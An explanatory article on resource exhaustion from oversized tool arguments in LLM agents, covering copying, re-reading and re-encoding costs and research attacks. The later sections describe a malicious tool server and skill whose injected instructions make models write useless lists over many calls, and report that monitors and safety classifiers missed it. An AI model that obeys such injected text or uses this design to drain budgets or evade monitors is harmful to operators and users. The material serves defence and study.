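# Oversized tool arguments in LLM agents: resource exhaustion, length limits and truncation

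## What a tool call is, and how its arguments become too large

A language-model agent is a program that uses a large language model (LLM) to carry out tasks by calling tools, such as tools that search the web, query a database or write a file. To call a tool, the model writes a structured message called a tool call. This message contains the tool's name and its arguments, which are the values the tool needs to run. A search tool needs the query, while a file-writing tool needs the file's location and the entire text to write there.

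Nothing in this arrangement keeps the text short, so a model can write several hundred thousand characters into one argument. The software around the model may hold it in memory, save it, log it and send it back to the model at every later step. Oversized arguments can exhaust memory, fill disks, take resources from other work or increase costs, whether or not anyone intended it. Engineers have proposed several defences: refusing input above a fixed size, truncating it and continuing, rejecting calls to tools that do not exist, and setting a budget for the agent's whole run. Which of these helps depends on where the large arguments come from and which resource they use up.

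### One call from start to finish

Suppose a user asks an agent to write up a meeting and save the result as a file. The host, which is the program that runs the agent, sends the model the user's request and a list of available tools. Each entry has a name, a description in ordinary English and a schema that formally specifies the tool's arguments and their types. The schema of a file-writing tool might require two strings, the file's path and its content.

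The model then writes a structured request to save the file. It cannot save the file itself, so the developer's code (or, for some tools, Anthropic's servers) carries out the request, as Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains. The arguments are sent as JSON, a common text format for structured data. In Anthropic's format, described in *Handle tool calls*, the request contains an identifier for the call, the name of the tool and an input object with the arguments. That object contains the complete meeting notes, which the model has to generate piece by piece like any other output.

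Next the host parses the JSON into a data structure in memory, looks up the tool's name among the tools it has registered, and checks the arguments against the schema. This check catches a missing path, or a number where a string belongs. It often misses oversized arguments, because JSON Schema, the usual language for these definitions, limits a string's length only if the developer sets a maximum. Without one, a string of ten million characters passes the check.

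If the checks succeed, the host runs the tool, which may be a function inside the host or part of a separate program called a tool server. Many hosts reach tool servers over the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024 as an open standard for listing tools and exchanging calls and results. When the tool is on a server, the host sends the argument over a connection, and the server has to receive, parse and hold it too.

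The tool writes the file and returns a result, perhaps one line of confirmation. The host adds the result to the transcript, the record of messages, calls and results so far. It attaches the call's identifier so that the model can match the result to the call, and an error flag if the call failed. Then the host sends the transcript to the model, which writes the next step.

In the example in Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude*, the argument is the name of a city and the result is its weather, so the transcript grows by a line or two. In the file-writing case, the result is a single line, but the model's tool call leaves the full meeting notes in the transcript even though the file is already on disk. Unless the host removes the notes, the model processes them again at every later turn, and the total input processed can grow much faster than the number of turns.

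### How much fits into one argument

Models read and write text in tokens, which can be as short as one letter or as long as a word. Google's *Understand and count tokens* estimates about four characters per token for Gemini models, which is also a rough guide for English text on other models. Providers set an output cap, the maximum number of tokens a model may write in one response. A tool call's argument is part of the response, so the cap also limits the argument's length.

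Anthropic's *Models overview* lists a cap of 128,000 tokens for all four of the company's current models, from the large Claude Fable 5.2 to the small Claude Haiku 5.5. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists the same cap for that model, and Google's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* lists a cap of 65,536. At four characters per token and one byte per character, 128,000 tokens is about 512 kilobytes and 65,536 tokens is about 262 kilobytes.

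These estimates can be too high or too low. The argument gets somewhat less than the whole cap because the response also has to hold the rest of the tool call and, on many reasoning models, the reasoning the model writes before answering. But the argument can also be larger than estimated, because four characters per token is only an average. Some tokenizers pack a long run of spaces into one token, and a Chinese character usually takes three bytes.

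Output caps have also risen. The older Claude Opus 4 can output at most 32,000 tokens, a quarter of the current figure. Anthropic has allowed up to 300,000 output tokens, or about 1.2 megabytes, on several models of the Claude 4 generation for requests in its batch service, which returns answers later in bulk.

A half-megabyte argument is smaller than many phone photographs, and a server with a few gigabytes of free memory could hold thousands of such arguments. One argument from a model is therefore unlikely to exhaust a host's memory. It would take many at once, or software that copies or expands each one.

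OpenAI charges $50 per million output tokens for GPT-6 Astra, so a response at the 128,000-token cap costs $6.40. If the prompt exceeds 272,000 tokens, OpenAI raises the output rate by half for the whole request, and the same response costs $9.60. A response of the same length from Claude Opus 5.5, at $20 per million, costs $2.56.

The cap applies to each response separately, and an agent may produce hundreds of responses in a run. It also applies only to text that a model writes, and some oversized arguments come from other sources.

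### Where the large arguments come from

The simplest cause is a user asking for bulk text. The user often has a good reason, such as needing a file with ten thousand rows of test data, but may also ask for filler out of malice. The user controls the wording of the request. The agent's operator chooses the model, the tools and any limits on the run, and the provider sets the output cap.

An attacker who is not the user can make the same request by putting it in a web page or an email that the agent reads. If the model complies, it writes a very long argument. This is a form of prompt injection, in which outside text changes a model's behaviour in a way the developer did not intend. The attacker has less control than a user, because the agent may never open the page and the model may not comply, but the attacker pays nothing for the attempt. *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language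 Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) treats inducing excessive generation as a class of threat in its own right, because it uses up computation that would otherwise serve other requests.

A malicious tool server is in a better position than the document because its operator writes the tools' descriptions and schemas, which the host gives to the model as guidance. The operator can therefore describe a tool as needing a very long argument. The operator also writes the tools' results and can use them to ask for another call. The operator cannot change the output cap, the host's own checks or the number of turns the host permits. The attacker's server has to handle the bytes of the oversized argument, but the victim pays for the tokens. An attacker who only wants to waste the victim's money can discard the argument on arrival.

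An oversized argument can also reach a tool server without a model. A tool server is software that accepts calls in a known format, and a short script can send those calls as well as an agent can. The sender then chooses the tool's name, the structure of the arguments and every byte in them. No output cap or per-token price applies, and no host checks the schema first. The size of the argument depends on the sender's connection and any limit the server's operator has set. The operator can also require a login. A server that runs on the user's own machine and communicates only with the host through a local channel is much less exposed, since an outsider would first have to get a program onto that machine.

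Arguments can also become too large by accident. Language models sometimes write the same phrase over and over. If this happens inside an argument, the model may not stop until it reaches the output cap, which leaves unfinished JSON that the host cannot parse. If the host simply retries, the model may loop again and add to the bill. Poor tool design can also make arguments larger than necessary. For example, an agent that can only replace whole files has to write out three thousand lines to change one. The developer has most of the control in these cases, and can offer a tool that edits part of a file, set an output cap below the provider's maximum, and decide how often the host retries.

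The effect of a defence depends on whether a model or a direct client writes the argument. A lower output cap limits how much a model can write in each response, whether the cause is a user, a document, a malicious server or an accident, but it doesn't affect a client that calls the tool server directly. A size limit on the tool server stops the direct client, but it takes effect on a model-written argument only after the operator has paid for the tokens. A check on size alone cannot distinguish ten thousand rows of a user's test data from ten thousand rows of filler.

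### What runs out

"Resource exhaustion" covers several different failures, and one argument can be harmless for one resource and ruinous for another.

The host and the tool server use memory according to how much data they hold at once, and they can reuse it after releasing that data. If memory runs out, the program may crash, and everyone who shares it loses service. A single request of a few gigabytes from a direct client could exhaust memory immediately, without using any tokens.

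Storage fills more slowly. Files, logs and saved transcripts stay until somebody deletes them, so modest arguments can add up over weeks. Even a half-megabyte argument may take up a lot of space if it is saved again with every step of every run.

Model capacity is the amount of text and computation that the model can handle. GPT-6 Astra accepts at most 922,000 tokens of input, which is enough for seven arguments at the output cap (896,000 tokens in total) but not eight. Long before that point, large transcripts take capacity from other work. OpenAI's lowest listed tier of access allows a million tokens a minute, and one request with the maximum input uses more than nine tenths of that. Other users of the same account may then have to wait, even though no machine has crashed or run out of disk space.

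A denial-of-wallet attack runs up the victim's bill for a service that charges by use, though the application may keep working throughout. The security organisation OWASP distinguished this from a crash in its 2025 guidance. The Japanese translation, *LLM10:2025 無制限の消費 (Unbounded Consumption)*, describes one scenario in which an attacker sends unusually large inputs until memory and processor load bring the application down. In another, the attacker exploits pay-per-use pricing until the provider can no longer bear the cost.

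Researchers often express such damage as an amplification factor, the resource consumed divided by a baseline. The factor means little unless the baseline is stated. If a 100-character request leads a model to write a 512,000-character argument, the factor is 5,120 relative to the length of the request but 1 relative to the length of the argument. The second factor rises above 1 only if the host or the tool server copies the argument.

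### OWASP's category of unbounded consumption

OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a non-profit foundation that publishes ranked lists of security risks. Its *Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026*, released in August (OWASP, 2026), ranks unbounded consumption sixth, up from tenth in the 2025 list. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, the category covers applications that allow excessive and uncontrolled inferences (runs of a model). The harms include interrupted service, unsustainable costs and model theft, which involves querying a model until it can be copied and has little to do with large arguments.

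The climb of four places is the longest on the list, according to *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) by the security firm Citadelo. It is weaker evidence of a rise in attacks than it may look. OWASP used incident data for the first time, drawing on 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. But Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a commentary by a maker of security software, reports that the incidents carry a quarter of the weight and a vote among practitioners carries the rest. The new rank therefore mostly measures what practitioners worry about, and the ranking has no separate figure for oversized tool arguments.

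Invicti says the OWASP entry's focus has moved from denial of service to cost asymmetry, in which attackers trigger "disproportionately expensive computation at negligible cost to themselves", in OWASP's words. Reasoning models and chains of tools connected over MCP both raise the cost of a single crafted input. Limiting the number of requests is therefore not enough, and the 2026 entry calls for cost controls that count tokens, spending caps, and circuit breakers, which halt an agent when its activity passes a set limit.

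Citadelo goes further and says the problem is neither the size nor the number of requests. This is true of a one-line prompt that sets off hours of paid work, but not of a direct client, where the problem can be entirely the size of the request. A direct client also involves no inference, so it falls outside the category as Infosecurity Magazine summarises it. An older definition from MITRE, an American non-profit that maintains a catalogue of software weaknesses, fits this case better. It describes a flaw that lets an adversary make a product consume excessive resources without doing equivalent work or proving authorization. This covers both a script that fills a tool server's memory and a prompt that uses up a budget, but not an agent stuck in a repetition loop, because no adversary is involved.

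## How one argument is copied, re-read and expanded

After a model writes an argument, the software around it makes more copies, mostly for ordinary record-keeping. The transcript keeps one because the model needs a record of what it has already done. Others let an operator resume a crashed run, debug a failure or show a user their past sessions. The total space these copies take up depends mainly on how often each system saves the argument again.

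| Place | What puts the argument there | When another copy appears |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript | The model's tool call | The host resends it with every later model call |
| Echoed result | A tool that returns or quotes its input | The host resends it with every later model call |
| Saved run state | A snapshot that lets the host resume the run | At each snapshot, unless the host saves only changes |
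| Trace | Monitoring code that records each operation | In the record of the tool call, and often in those of later model calls |
| Error report | A failure message that quotes the value | At each failed attempt |
| Application database | The product's own history of sessions | Whenever the application saves the history again |

### Copies that the model reads again

Software that trims the transcript often leaves tool arguments in place. Anthropic's *Context editing* describes a feature that removes old tool results, by default once the input passes 100,000 tokens. The feature keeps the three most recent calls with their results and replaces each older result with a placeholder. It also keeps the arguments of the older calls unless the developer turns on a separate option.

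Deep Agents, LangChain's agent framework, also deals with results first. It moves large results to files as soon as they arrive, but waits until the transcript passes a threshold before moving old write and edit arguments. It then replaces the stored text with a reference, a short identifier for data stored elsewhere, according to LangChain's manual. LangChain probably treats the two differently because a model can often fetch a result again, while its past calls are its only record of what it did.

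A failed tool call can add a second copy of its argument to the conversation. ByteDance's *[Stability][BUG-003] Large write_file failures amplify token usage* (2026) is a bug report about DeerFlow, an open-source agent. When DeerFlow generates a large web page, the call that writes the file can fail because the model's output stops early and leaves the argument incomplete. The error handling may then put the attempted file contents back into the conversation. In the report's log, the input grew from 29,324 tokens to 46,564 between one model call and the next.

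Nobody was attacking the system during these calls. The model wrote 8,192 tokens in the first one, which accounts for less than half of the 17,240-token increase. The remaining 9,048 tokens would fit one echo of the same text plus an error message, although the log doesn't break the figure down. The next call also produced exactly 8,192 tokens, so the model had probably hit its output cap again.

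An error message that quotes an oversized field in full adds a copy of the field to the log and, if the host returns the error to the model, another to the transcript. A message such as "field too long" takes only a few tokens.

### Copies kept for recovery, monitoring and history

LangGraph, LangChain's library for building agents as graphs of connected steps, saves a snapshot called a checkpoint after each step. LangChain's *Checkpointers* explains that by default each checkpoint contains the full value of everything in the run's state. A graph with two consecutive steps leaves four checkpoints, because LangGraph also saves one before the input arrives and one before the first step runs. It also stores each step's output separately, so it doesn't have to repeat finished work if another part of the same step fails.

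LangChain warns that long conversations can make this storage grow significantly. DeltaChannel, a beta feature, stores only the changes. Developers can also set LangGraph to save only when the run ends, but a crash before then loses the run's progress.

Developers use traces to see what a program did. Many systems write traces in the format of OpenTelemetry, an open standard that gives each operation a record called a span, with attributes such as the tool's name. OpenTelemetry's *Common specification concepts* sets default limits of 128 attributes per record and 64 levels of nesting, but no default limit on the length of a value. It warns that unlimited attributes can quickly exhaust memory and cause crashes that are hard to recover from. If an operator sets a maximum length, the library must truncate longer strings.

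OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* makes a tool call's arguments an opt-in attribute. For production systems with a lot of data, it recommends storing the content elsewhere and putting a reference in the trace. An operator who records everything in the spans may get more copies of an argument than expected, because each model call's span includes the chat history, which repeats earlier tool calls and their arguments.

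Some products set their own limits on how much of an argument they record. By default, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has tracing off and redacts tool inputs. If an operator turns on content recording, Claude Code cuts each value at 60 KB by default and records its original length, so the operator can still tell that an argument was oversized. In its event logs, it truncates strings over 512 characters and limits a call's arguments to about 4,000 characters in total.

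An operator can also choose to keep far more. Panther, a security-monitoring company, documents a Claude Code setting that writes the full body of each model request and response to files. Each request contains the transcript, so those files would repeat an old argument at every call. Defaults vary even between Anthropic's own agent products. Spencer Niemi, writing for the software company Elastic, reports that Claude Code redacts arguments unless the operator asks for them, while Cowork includes full details automatically.

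Removing text from the model's context doesn't delete it from the application's own records. The agent framework Agno, for example, can keep session and run history in a SQLite database. Anthropic's context editing happens on Anthropic's servers, so it doesn't change that database, and the developer still has to decide how long to keep the records.

### What re-reading costs

Suppose an argument of T tokens stays in the transcript for N later model calls. It adds T input tokens to each call, or N × T in total. An argument written at the start of a long run therefore uses many more tokens than one of the same length written in the last call, which is never sent back as input.

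An argument of 200,000 bytes is about 50,000 tokens. If the tool echoes it once, the transcript holds two copies, or 100,000 tokens. Over 20 later calls, the model reads 2 million tokens of this text, which is 40 times the argument's length. Only the first copy uses output tokens, because the tool produces the echo.

Saved state can grow just as much. The two copies take 400,000 bytes, so if the host saves its full state after each of the 20 steps, the saved copies total 8 MB. That is trivial for one run, but a service with a thousand such runs a day would add 8 GB a day. Saving only the changes would take about 0.4 MB per run.

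A trace that records everything without a length limit would be about as large as the snapshots. The call itself would add three copies of the argument, one each in the model's output, the tool's arguments and the tool's result. Each of the 20 later model calls would add two more, for a total of 43 copies, or 8.6 MB.

The total rises faster when every turn adds new text. If each turn adds T tokens, the first model call re-reads none of them, the second re-reads T, the third 2T and the Nth (N−1) × T. Adding these up gives

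N(N−1)/2 × T.

If each of 10 turns adds 100,000 tokens, the turns add 1 million tokens in total, but the model re-reads 4.5 million. Doubling the number of turns to 20 raises the re-read total to 19 million, more than four times as much.

*Persistent Billable State* (Zhang, Xia et al., 2026) uses the same formula for tool results that a host keeps in the transcript, but adds N times the length of the initial prompt because every call includes it. The study concerns results, but the formula also applies to arguments, since both become input at the next call.

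Full snapshots follow almost the same pattern. At four bytes per token, each of the 10 turns adds 0.4 MB to the state, so the last snapshot holds 4 MB and all 10 together hold 22 MB.

### How context windows and caching change the cost

A model's context window, the maximum amount of text it can handle at once, limits how much any one call can re-read. In the ten-turn example, the tenth call re-reads 900,000 tokens, which just fits within GPT-6 Astra's input limit of 922,000. An eleventh call would need a million tokens, so the host would have to drop some text, summarise it or end the run.

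The context window limits how much history each call can re-read, but not the total over a run. *Measuring and Charging for Retained Context in Long-Context LLM Services* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) treats the history charged in one request as the smaller of all the history so far and the space left in the window after the new input. If the host drops old text to make room, the cost of each request levels off. The total for the session keeps rising, but linearly instead of quadratically, and each further call may still re-read almost a full window.

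The context window only weakly limits how much a model re-reads when each turn adds little text. At 1,000 tokens a turn, GPT-6 Astra could make 922 calls before the accumulated text alone filled its input, and by then it would have re-read about 425 million tokens.

Trimming can take effect much earlier, but the saving depends on what is trimmed. If the 50,000-token argument is echoed once, the two copies total 100,000 tokens, and with the rest of the prompt they exceed Anthropic's default threshold. Suppose each of the 20 later model calls makes one small tool call. The echo stays for three calls, while its tool use is among the three most recent, and is then removed. The argument stays for all 20, so the model reads 1.15 million tokens of the two copies instead of 2 million. If the developer also clears arguments, the total falls to 300,000.

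Summarising the whole transcript removes more, but it can also remove a large argument before its tool call returns a result. Anthropic offers a version of this, called compaction, that runs in the developer's program. By default, it starts when a model call's input and output together exceed 100,000 tokens. If a tool call is still waiting for its result at that point, the software removes the call before writing the summary, and the model may have to write it again. A large argument could trigger its own removal this way, and the developer could pay for its output twice. An argument that exceeds the threshold by itself could trigger compaction again on the next attempt.

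Prompt caching lowers the price of re-reading but not the amount of text re-read. The provider stores its computation for the start of a prompt and charges less when a later prompt begins with exactly the same text. Lu and colleagues compare three price schedules, two from DeepSeek and one from Qwen, in which cached input costs between 2% and 12.5% of the normal price.

In the 20-call example, the first call reads the 100,000 tokens at full price and the other 19 can read them from the cache. At those rates, the 2 million tokens cost as much as 138,000 to 337,500 uncached tokens, before any charge for writing to the cache. The saving is smaller if every turn adds new text. In the ten-turn example, the model reads 900,000 of the 4.5 million tokens for the first time, so those cost the full price.

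Caching also saves the provider computation. Lu and colleagues ran a small open model on a laptop graphics card with a prompt of 65,536 tokens. The median request took 48.1 seconds without the cache and 0.21 seconds with it, and the compute cost fell by a factor of 237. A large commercial model would have different absolute costs. Their cost figures also leave out the memory the cache uses, about 1.9 GB for a 64,000-token context in their setup.

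These savings depend on the prompt staying the same. When Lu and colleagues deliberately repeated a prompt, all 240 repeat requests used the cache, but in another of their experiments the cache-hit rate was 56%. Trimming an old result also reduces caching, because the text after that point no longer matches the cached prompt. Anthropic lets developers set a minimum amount to clear each time, so that the host doesn't lose a large cached prompt to save a few hundred tokens. Cached tokens cost less but still take up space in the context window.

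### Growth through repeated encoding

The copies described so far are the same length as the original, but encoding can make a copy longer. JSON marks the start and end of a string with quotation marks. The encoder puts a backslash before any quotation mark or backslash inside the string.

One quotation mark therefore takes two characters after one encoding. If a program puts that JSON text inside another JSON string, the encoder has to escape both characters, making four. A third encoding makes eight. After n encodings, the quotation mark takes 2^n characters, all of them backslashes except the last. A backslash in the original text grows at the same rate, while ordinary letters and digits don't grow.

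A log record from August 2026, published by Origin, stores the arguments of a Claude Code call to a command-line tool as a JSON string inside a larger JSON record. The arguments took 128 bytes, including eight quotation marks. Escaping those marks once added eight characters, an increase of about 6%.

Suppose a tenth of the 200,000-byte argument consists of quotation marks, as might happen with a table of short text values. Three encodings expand it to about 340,000 bytes, and ten expand it to about 20.7 MB, almost all of which is backslashes.

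Most systems encode a value a fixed number of times, perhaps once for the tool call and again for the log, so the expansion is a constant factor. It becomes exponential only when software re-encodes its own earlier output. For example, an error handler might include the full text of the previous error in each new one, or two agents might forward each other's messages as quoted text. Each round then adds another level of encoding.

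The model's limits can stop some of these loops. If the model writes the nested text itself, every backslash counts toward its output limit. If the host sends the text back as input, the example argument would exceed GPT-6 Astra's input limit at the eighth encoding, assuming about four characters per token. A loop between two ordinary programs has neither limit and can continue until something runs out of memory or rejects the message.

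A limit on nesting may not help either. OpenTelemetry's limit of 64 levels applies to lists and maps nested inside one another, but JSON text stored as a string counts as a single value, however deeply its contents are nested. A limit on string length would cap its size.

Binary data can expand in a similar way. Software often writes it as text using an encoding called Base64, which makes it about a third longer. Repeated encoding also makes the data grow exponentially, but more slowly, so ten encodings would make it almost 18 times longer.

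### Which kinds of growth need an attacker

The three kinds of growth differ little after a few rounds but greatly after twenty. In this table, the first two rows are in multiples of T, and the last is the number of characters that one quotation mark takes up.

| What happens | Growth | 5 rounds | 10 rounds | 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The host keeps one argument for N later calls | Linear | 5 | 10 | 20 |
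| Each of N turns adds an argument of the same size | Quadratic | 10 | 45 | 190 |
| Software encodes its own output again each round | Exponential | 32 | 1,024 | 1,048,576 |

None of these kinds of growth requires an attacker. Linear growth happens whenever a host keeps an argument, and quadratic growth happens whenever an agent keeps adding to its transcript. Zhang and colleagues describe re-reading tool results as ordinary overhead for maintaining continuity in harmless work.

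An attacker can worsen both linear and quadratic growth by increasing the size of the arguments or the number of turns. Linear growth requires only one large argument in the transcript early in a long run. For quadratic growth, the agent has to keep running, which a malicious tool server can encourage through the results it returns.

Exponential growth requires a loop that encodes its own output. An attacker who finds such a loop can trigger this growth with a fairly short argument. Without one, an attacker who sends heavily escaped text straight to a tool server has to send every backslash, so the escaping provides no amplification. Developers can fix this flaw by passing earlier messages along as structured data or by replacing them with a reference.

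## Experiments that made agents consume too much

In 2026, researchers tested six models against a malicious tool server that requests long arguments and keeps the agent making calls. The models wrote most of the wasted text into their tool arguments, whereas most other studies of agents' resource use concern large tool results or long chains of calls.

### A server that asks for useless lists

The researchers took harmless tools and changed only the argument descriptions, progress messages and error messages, all of which the model reads. They left the tools' names, code and final results alone. In the new text, they instructed the model to include in every call a step number and a long list of numbers that serves no purpose.

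When a call contains the whole list, the server reports that the job is in progress and requests the next step. If the model shortens the list, the server requests the same step again. At the last step, it returns the real result, which is exactly what the harmless tool would have returned. The attack doesn't alter the user's request, so nothing happens until the agent chooses the tool for a legitimate task.

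This design gets around the output cap because the cap applies to each response separately. If the cap is M tokens, one response can produce at most M, but n calls can produce up to nM. The researchers set M at 16,384 and budgeted six calls per query, for a maximum of 98,304 tokens. A lower cap would shorten each response without limiting the number of calls. In this case, the context window also limited the number of calls, because eight arguments of the maximum length would have filled all 131,072 tokens.

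The researchers wrote a first version of the text by hand, then ran an automated search over small changes in wording. The search favoured versions that reliably kept the agent going from step to step, and then those that also produced full-length lists.

The six models, which included Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen3 32B and Mistral Large, all ran on one machine with eight GPUs. The tasks came from ToolBench and BFCL, two benchmarks for tool use, and each task needed only one tool. The tools returned fixed placeholder values instead of live data, so the experiments tested a simulated agent rather than a production system.

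### What the lists used up

With the harmless tools, the models wrote between 87 and 1,298 output tokens per query. Under attack, they wrote between 57,255 and 90,298.

| Model and benchmark | Harmless run (output tokens) | Under attack (output tokens) | Amplification factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, BFCL | 87 | 57,255 | 658 |
| Llama, ToolBench | 260 | 81,830 | 315 |
| Seed, BFCL | 950 | 90,298 | 95 |
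| Seed, ToolBench | 1,298 | 85,037 | 66 |

Mistral's attack used the fewest tokens but has the highest factor, 658, because its harmless run was so short. Seed wrote 58% more tokens than Mistral on the same benchmark, but its factor is 95.

The attack succeeded in 76% to 96% of cases, depending on the model and benchmark. With the harmless tools, the agents completed 84% to 100% of their tasks. The user still gets the right answer when the attack works, so the answer doesn't reveal the attack.

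Extra turns alone don't explain these figures. An earlier attack, OverThink, uses a trigger in the text a model reads to make it reason at length. It produced at most 13,053 tokens, which is below the cap for one response. When the researchers repeated the trigger over six tool calls with a harmless server, the maximum was only 15,426. Their hand-written version of the malicious server produced between 32,853 and 71,032 tokens without automated search, although it succeeded less often. An attacker could therefore cause much of the damage without the search.

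The attack sharply increased use of the KV cache, the GPU memory where a model stores intermediate results for each token it is working with. Requests running at the same time share this space. Peak occupancy rose from less than 1% in most harmless runs to between 35% and 74%, and energy use rose by a factor of roughly 100 to 560. The attack didn't come close to exhausting the host's memory, because even 90,298 tokens is only about 360 KB of text.

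The attack also slowed ordinary tasks running on the same machine, which processed about half as many tokens per second. The loss ranged from 35% with GLM to 66% with Qwen.

The token counts include only output. Six arguments of 11,000 tokens each add up to 66,000 output tokens, but if they stay in the transcript, the model processes them again as input on every later call, which adds 231,000 input tokens by the time it gives its final answer.

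### Monitors missed the attack, and caps only limited it

The researchers tested three kinds of defence. One was a filter based on perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to a language model. Such filters can catch the garbled strings used in some attacks, but the perplexity scores of the malicious server's messages were well within the range of harmless tool descriptions.

Monitoring did no better. The researchers asked the model whether it should abort its own behaviour, and they gave the full record of each run to two safety classifiers, Qwen-Guard-3 and Llama-Guard-3. Each method flagged the attack less than 3% of the time, although all three often flagged OverThink. The classifiers look for unsafe content, which a list of numbers doesn't contain. The server also presents the lists as a required part of the procedure, so they don't look off-task.

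The third defence was a fixed cap on either the tokens or the tool calls in a session. Caps limited the worst-case consumption, but the attack still succeeded often with most models, even under tight caps, because it adapted to use as much as it could under the cap. A cap of 20,000 tokens would cut token use in the Mistral case by almost two thirds, but that would still be 230 times the 87 tokens used in the harmless run. A cap close to 87 tokens would cut off longer legitimate tasks.

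None of these defences limited the length of a single argument, so the experiment doesn't show how well such a limit would work. Each list had to fit within 16,384 tokens, or about 65 KB. A limit chosen to protect a server's memory would probably be higher than that and let every list through.

### The same attack on a working assistant

In *Clawdrain*, Dong, Feng and Wang (2026) tried the same design on OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that people run on their own machines. Users can extend OpenClaw with skills, which are packages of written instructions and scripts, and its public registry has more than 5,700 of them. The researchers wrote a malicious skill that fetches news headlines but first requires a series of lists. They tested it on three commercial models with real billing, using settings that ranged from two lists of 50 numbers to five lists of 2,000.

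Gemini and DeepSeek wrote short scripts to generate the numbers instead of writing the lists out, since OpenClaw can give its agent a command line. The researchers estimated about one token per number, so writing out five lists of 2,000 numbers should have taken some 10,000 output tokens. Gemini used only 1,273 in the whole run, and DeepSeek used 3,667.

Costs rose anyway, because each extra step sent the transcript through the model again. Across all settings, the attack used between 2.74 and 16.40 times as many input tokens as a normal request. The figures for the largest setting are:

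| Model | Input tokens, normal request | Input tokens, attack | Input factor | Cost, normal request | Cost, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13,337 | 218,697 | 16.40 | $0.02 | $0.29 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 54,011 | 154,844 | 2.87 | $0.01 | $0.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60,593 | 310,394 | 5.12 | $0.19 | $1.01 |

These costs are upper bounds because the researchers priced the input under attack at the full rate, although more than 90% of it came from the providers' caches. The factors also vary between runs. Another recorded run of the largest setting with Gemini used 8.89 times as many tokens as its own baseline, rather than 16.40 times.

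The most expensive run used Claude in the largest setting. The transcript grew so long that the host had to compact it, and the agent never returned the headlines. Claude succeeded in the two smaller settings, which cost $0.74 and $0.80.

Dong and colleagues also tried a version that changed a value at each step, so the agent couldn't reuse a saved list. DeepSeek read the new value and updated its script. The change added some coordination work but didn't force the model to write the lists itself.

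Scripting also weakens the output cap as a limit on argument size, because a model with access to a command line can pass a tool far more text than it could write in one response. A list of the numbers from 1 to 2,000 is only about 9 KB, but a script no longer than that could generate a list thousands of times as long.

A user might notice the attack, depending on the interface. In one successful run, Gemini made nine more model calls than for a normal request and took 56 seconds longer. A chat window could show the repeated tool calls, while a terminal might show only brief progress messages. If the skill runs on a schedule, the user may see nothing at the time, but the activity still appears in logs and usage records.

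### Filling memory and disks

Some attacks exhaust the machine that runs the agent. Luo, Dai and colleagues built a tool called AgentDoS to find the flaws that allow this (*Autonomy Comes with Costs*, USENIX Security Symposium, 2026).

AgentDoS first searches an agent's source code for places that add data to memory or write it to disk. For each one, it checks whether the agent releases the data after one exchange, at the end of the session or never. It then discards places that users can't influence or that already have a size limit.

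For the remaining places, a language model writes requests in ordinary English that should trigger them. AgentDoS sends each request to the running agent, measures the memory or disk space the agent uses, and has the model revise the most promising requests. It reports a flaw if the agent stops responding.

The researchers tested 20 open-source agents and found 36 previously unknown flaws in 16 of them. Twenty of the flaws exhausted disk space and 16 exhausted memory. By publication, 15 of the 36 had received identifiers in CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities.

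In the paper's main example, the agent downloads files and never deletes them. An attacker can keep opening sessions and requesting files until the disk is full. Another agent loads the contents of every web address in a list into memory, even if the same address appears a thousand times. In both cases the arguments are small compared with the data the agent fetches, so limiting argument length would do little to prevent the damage.

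One agent stores tool arguments in memory as part of a history that includes the user's input, the model's plan and the tool's output from each exchange. The plan contains the tool call, so the call's arguments stay in memory until the session ends. By default, the agent sends none of this history back to the model, so the context window doesn't limit the history's growth. But the attack the researchers describe filled the history with database results, not long arguments.

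Luo and colleagues also considered a part of the agent RAGFlow that stores the model's output. They judged an attack on it impractical because, at about 2 KB per normal output, the attack would take more than 24 hours. Current models can write much longer responses, but these take longer to generate.

The researchers gave an agent 4 GB of memory if its developers hadn't stated a minimum. Filling that much memory with model-written text would take about a billion output tokens, costing $50,000 at GPT-6 Astra's rate. Unless the software makes many copies of each argument, the operator's budget is likely to run out before the machine's memory does. None of the cases described in the paper depends on a tool or error message echoing an argument.

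Logs are a more plausible place for arguments to build up. The researchers studied why the five best-known agents kept data after an exchange. Of the places that never released their data, 62.1% served operational purposes such as logging, and the rest stored files that tools had downloaded.

The test conditions made it fairly easy to exhaust an agent's resources. Each agent ran on its stated minimum hardware, or on 4 GB of memory and 10 GB of disk space if it had no stated minimum, and some test files were about 30 GB. A larger server would last longer, but an agent that never deletes its downloads can eventually fill any disk. AutoGPT's developers have since limited each download to 100 MB and each run's directory to 1 GB, and the agent now deletes the directory when the task ends.

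Luo and colleagues argue that attacks on the model itself are unlikely to slow an agent for other users, because most agents use models hosted by large providers that isolate their customers from one another. Their argument doesn't apply to operators who run the model on their own GPUs, as in the experiment with the useless lists. Even with a hosted model, an attack could use up an account's rate limit and delay its other users.

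### The factors measure different things

*OTora* (ICML 2026) reports an attack that increased reasoning tokens by a factor of up to 10 with almost no loss of accuracy. *Crabs* (2024) reports that a crafted prompt can worsen a service's performance by a factor of up to 250. *Bounded Autonomy* (2026) discusses AgentDoS alongside attacks through retained tool results, which raise recurring input costs instead.

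| Attack | What the factor measures | Baseline | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server that asks for useless lists | Output tokens | The same kind of query with a harmless tool | 66 to 658 |
| Dong and colleagues | Total input tokens | A normal OpenClaw request | 2.74 to 16.40 |
| *OTora* | Reasoning tokens | The agent without the attack | Up to 10 |
| *Crabs* | Loss of service performance | Normal service | Up to 250 |

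AgentDoS isn't in the table because it tests whether an agent stops responding and doesn't calculate an amplification factor.

The highest factor for the useless lists is 40 times the highest for Clawdrain, but we can infer little from this about which attack does more harm. The factor for the useless lists compares output tokens with a simulated run of 87 tokens, while Clawdrain's compares input tokens with a real assistant's normal request, which already uses at least 13,337.

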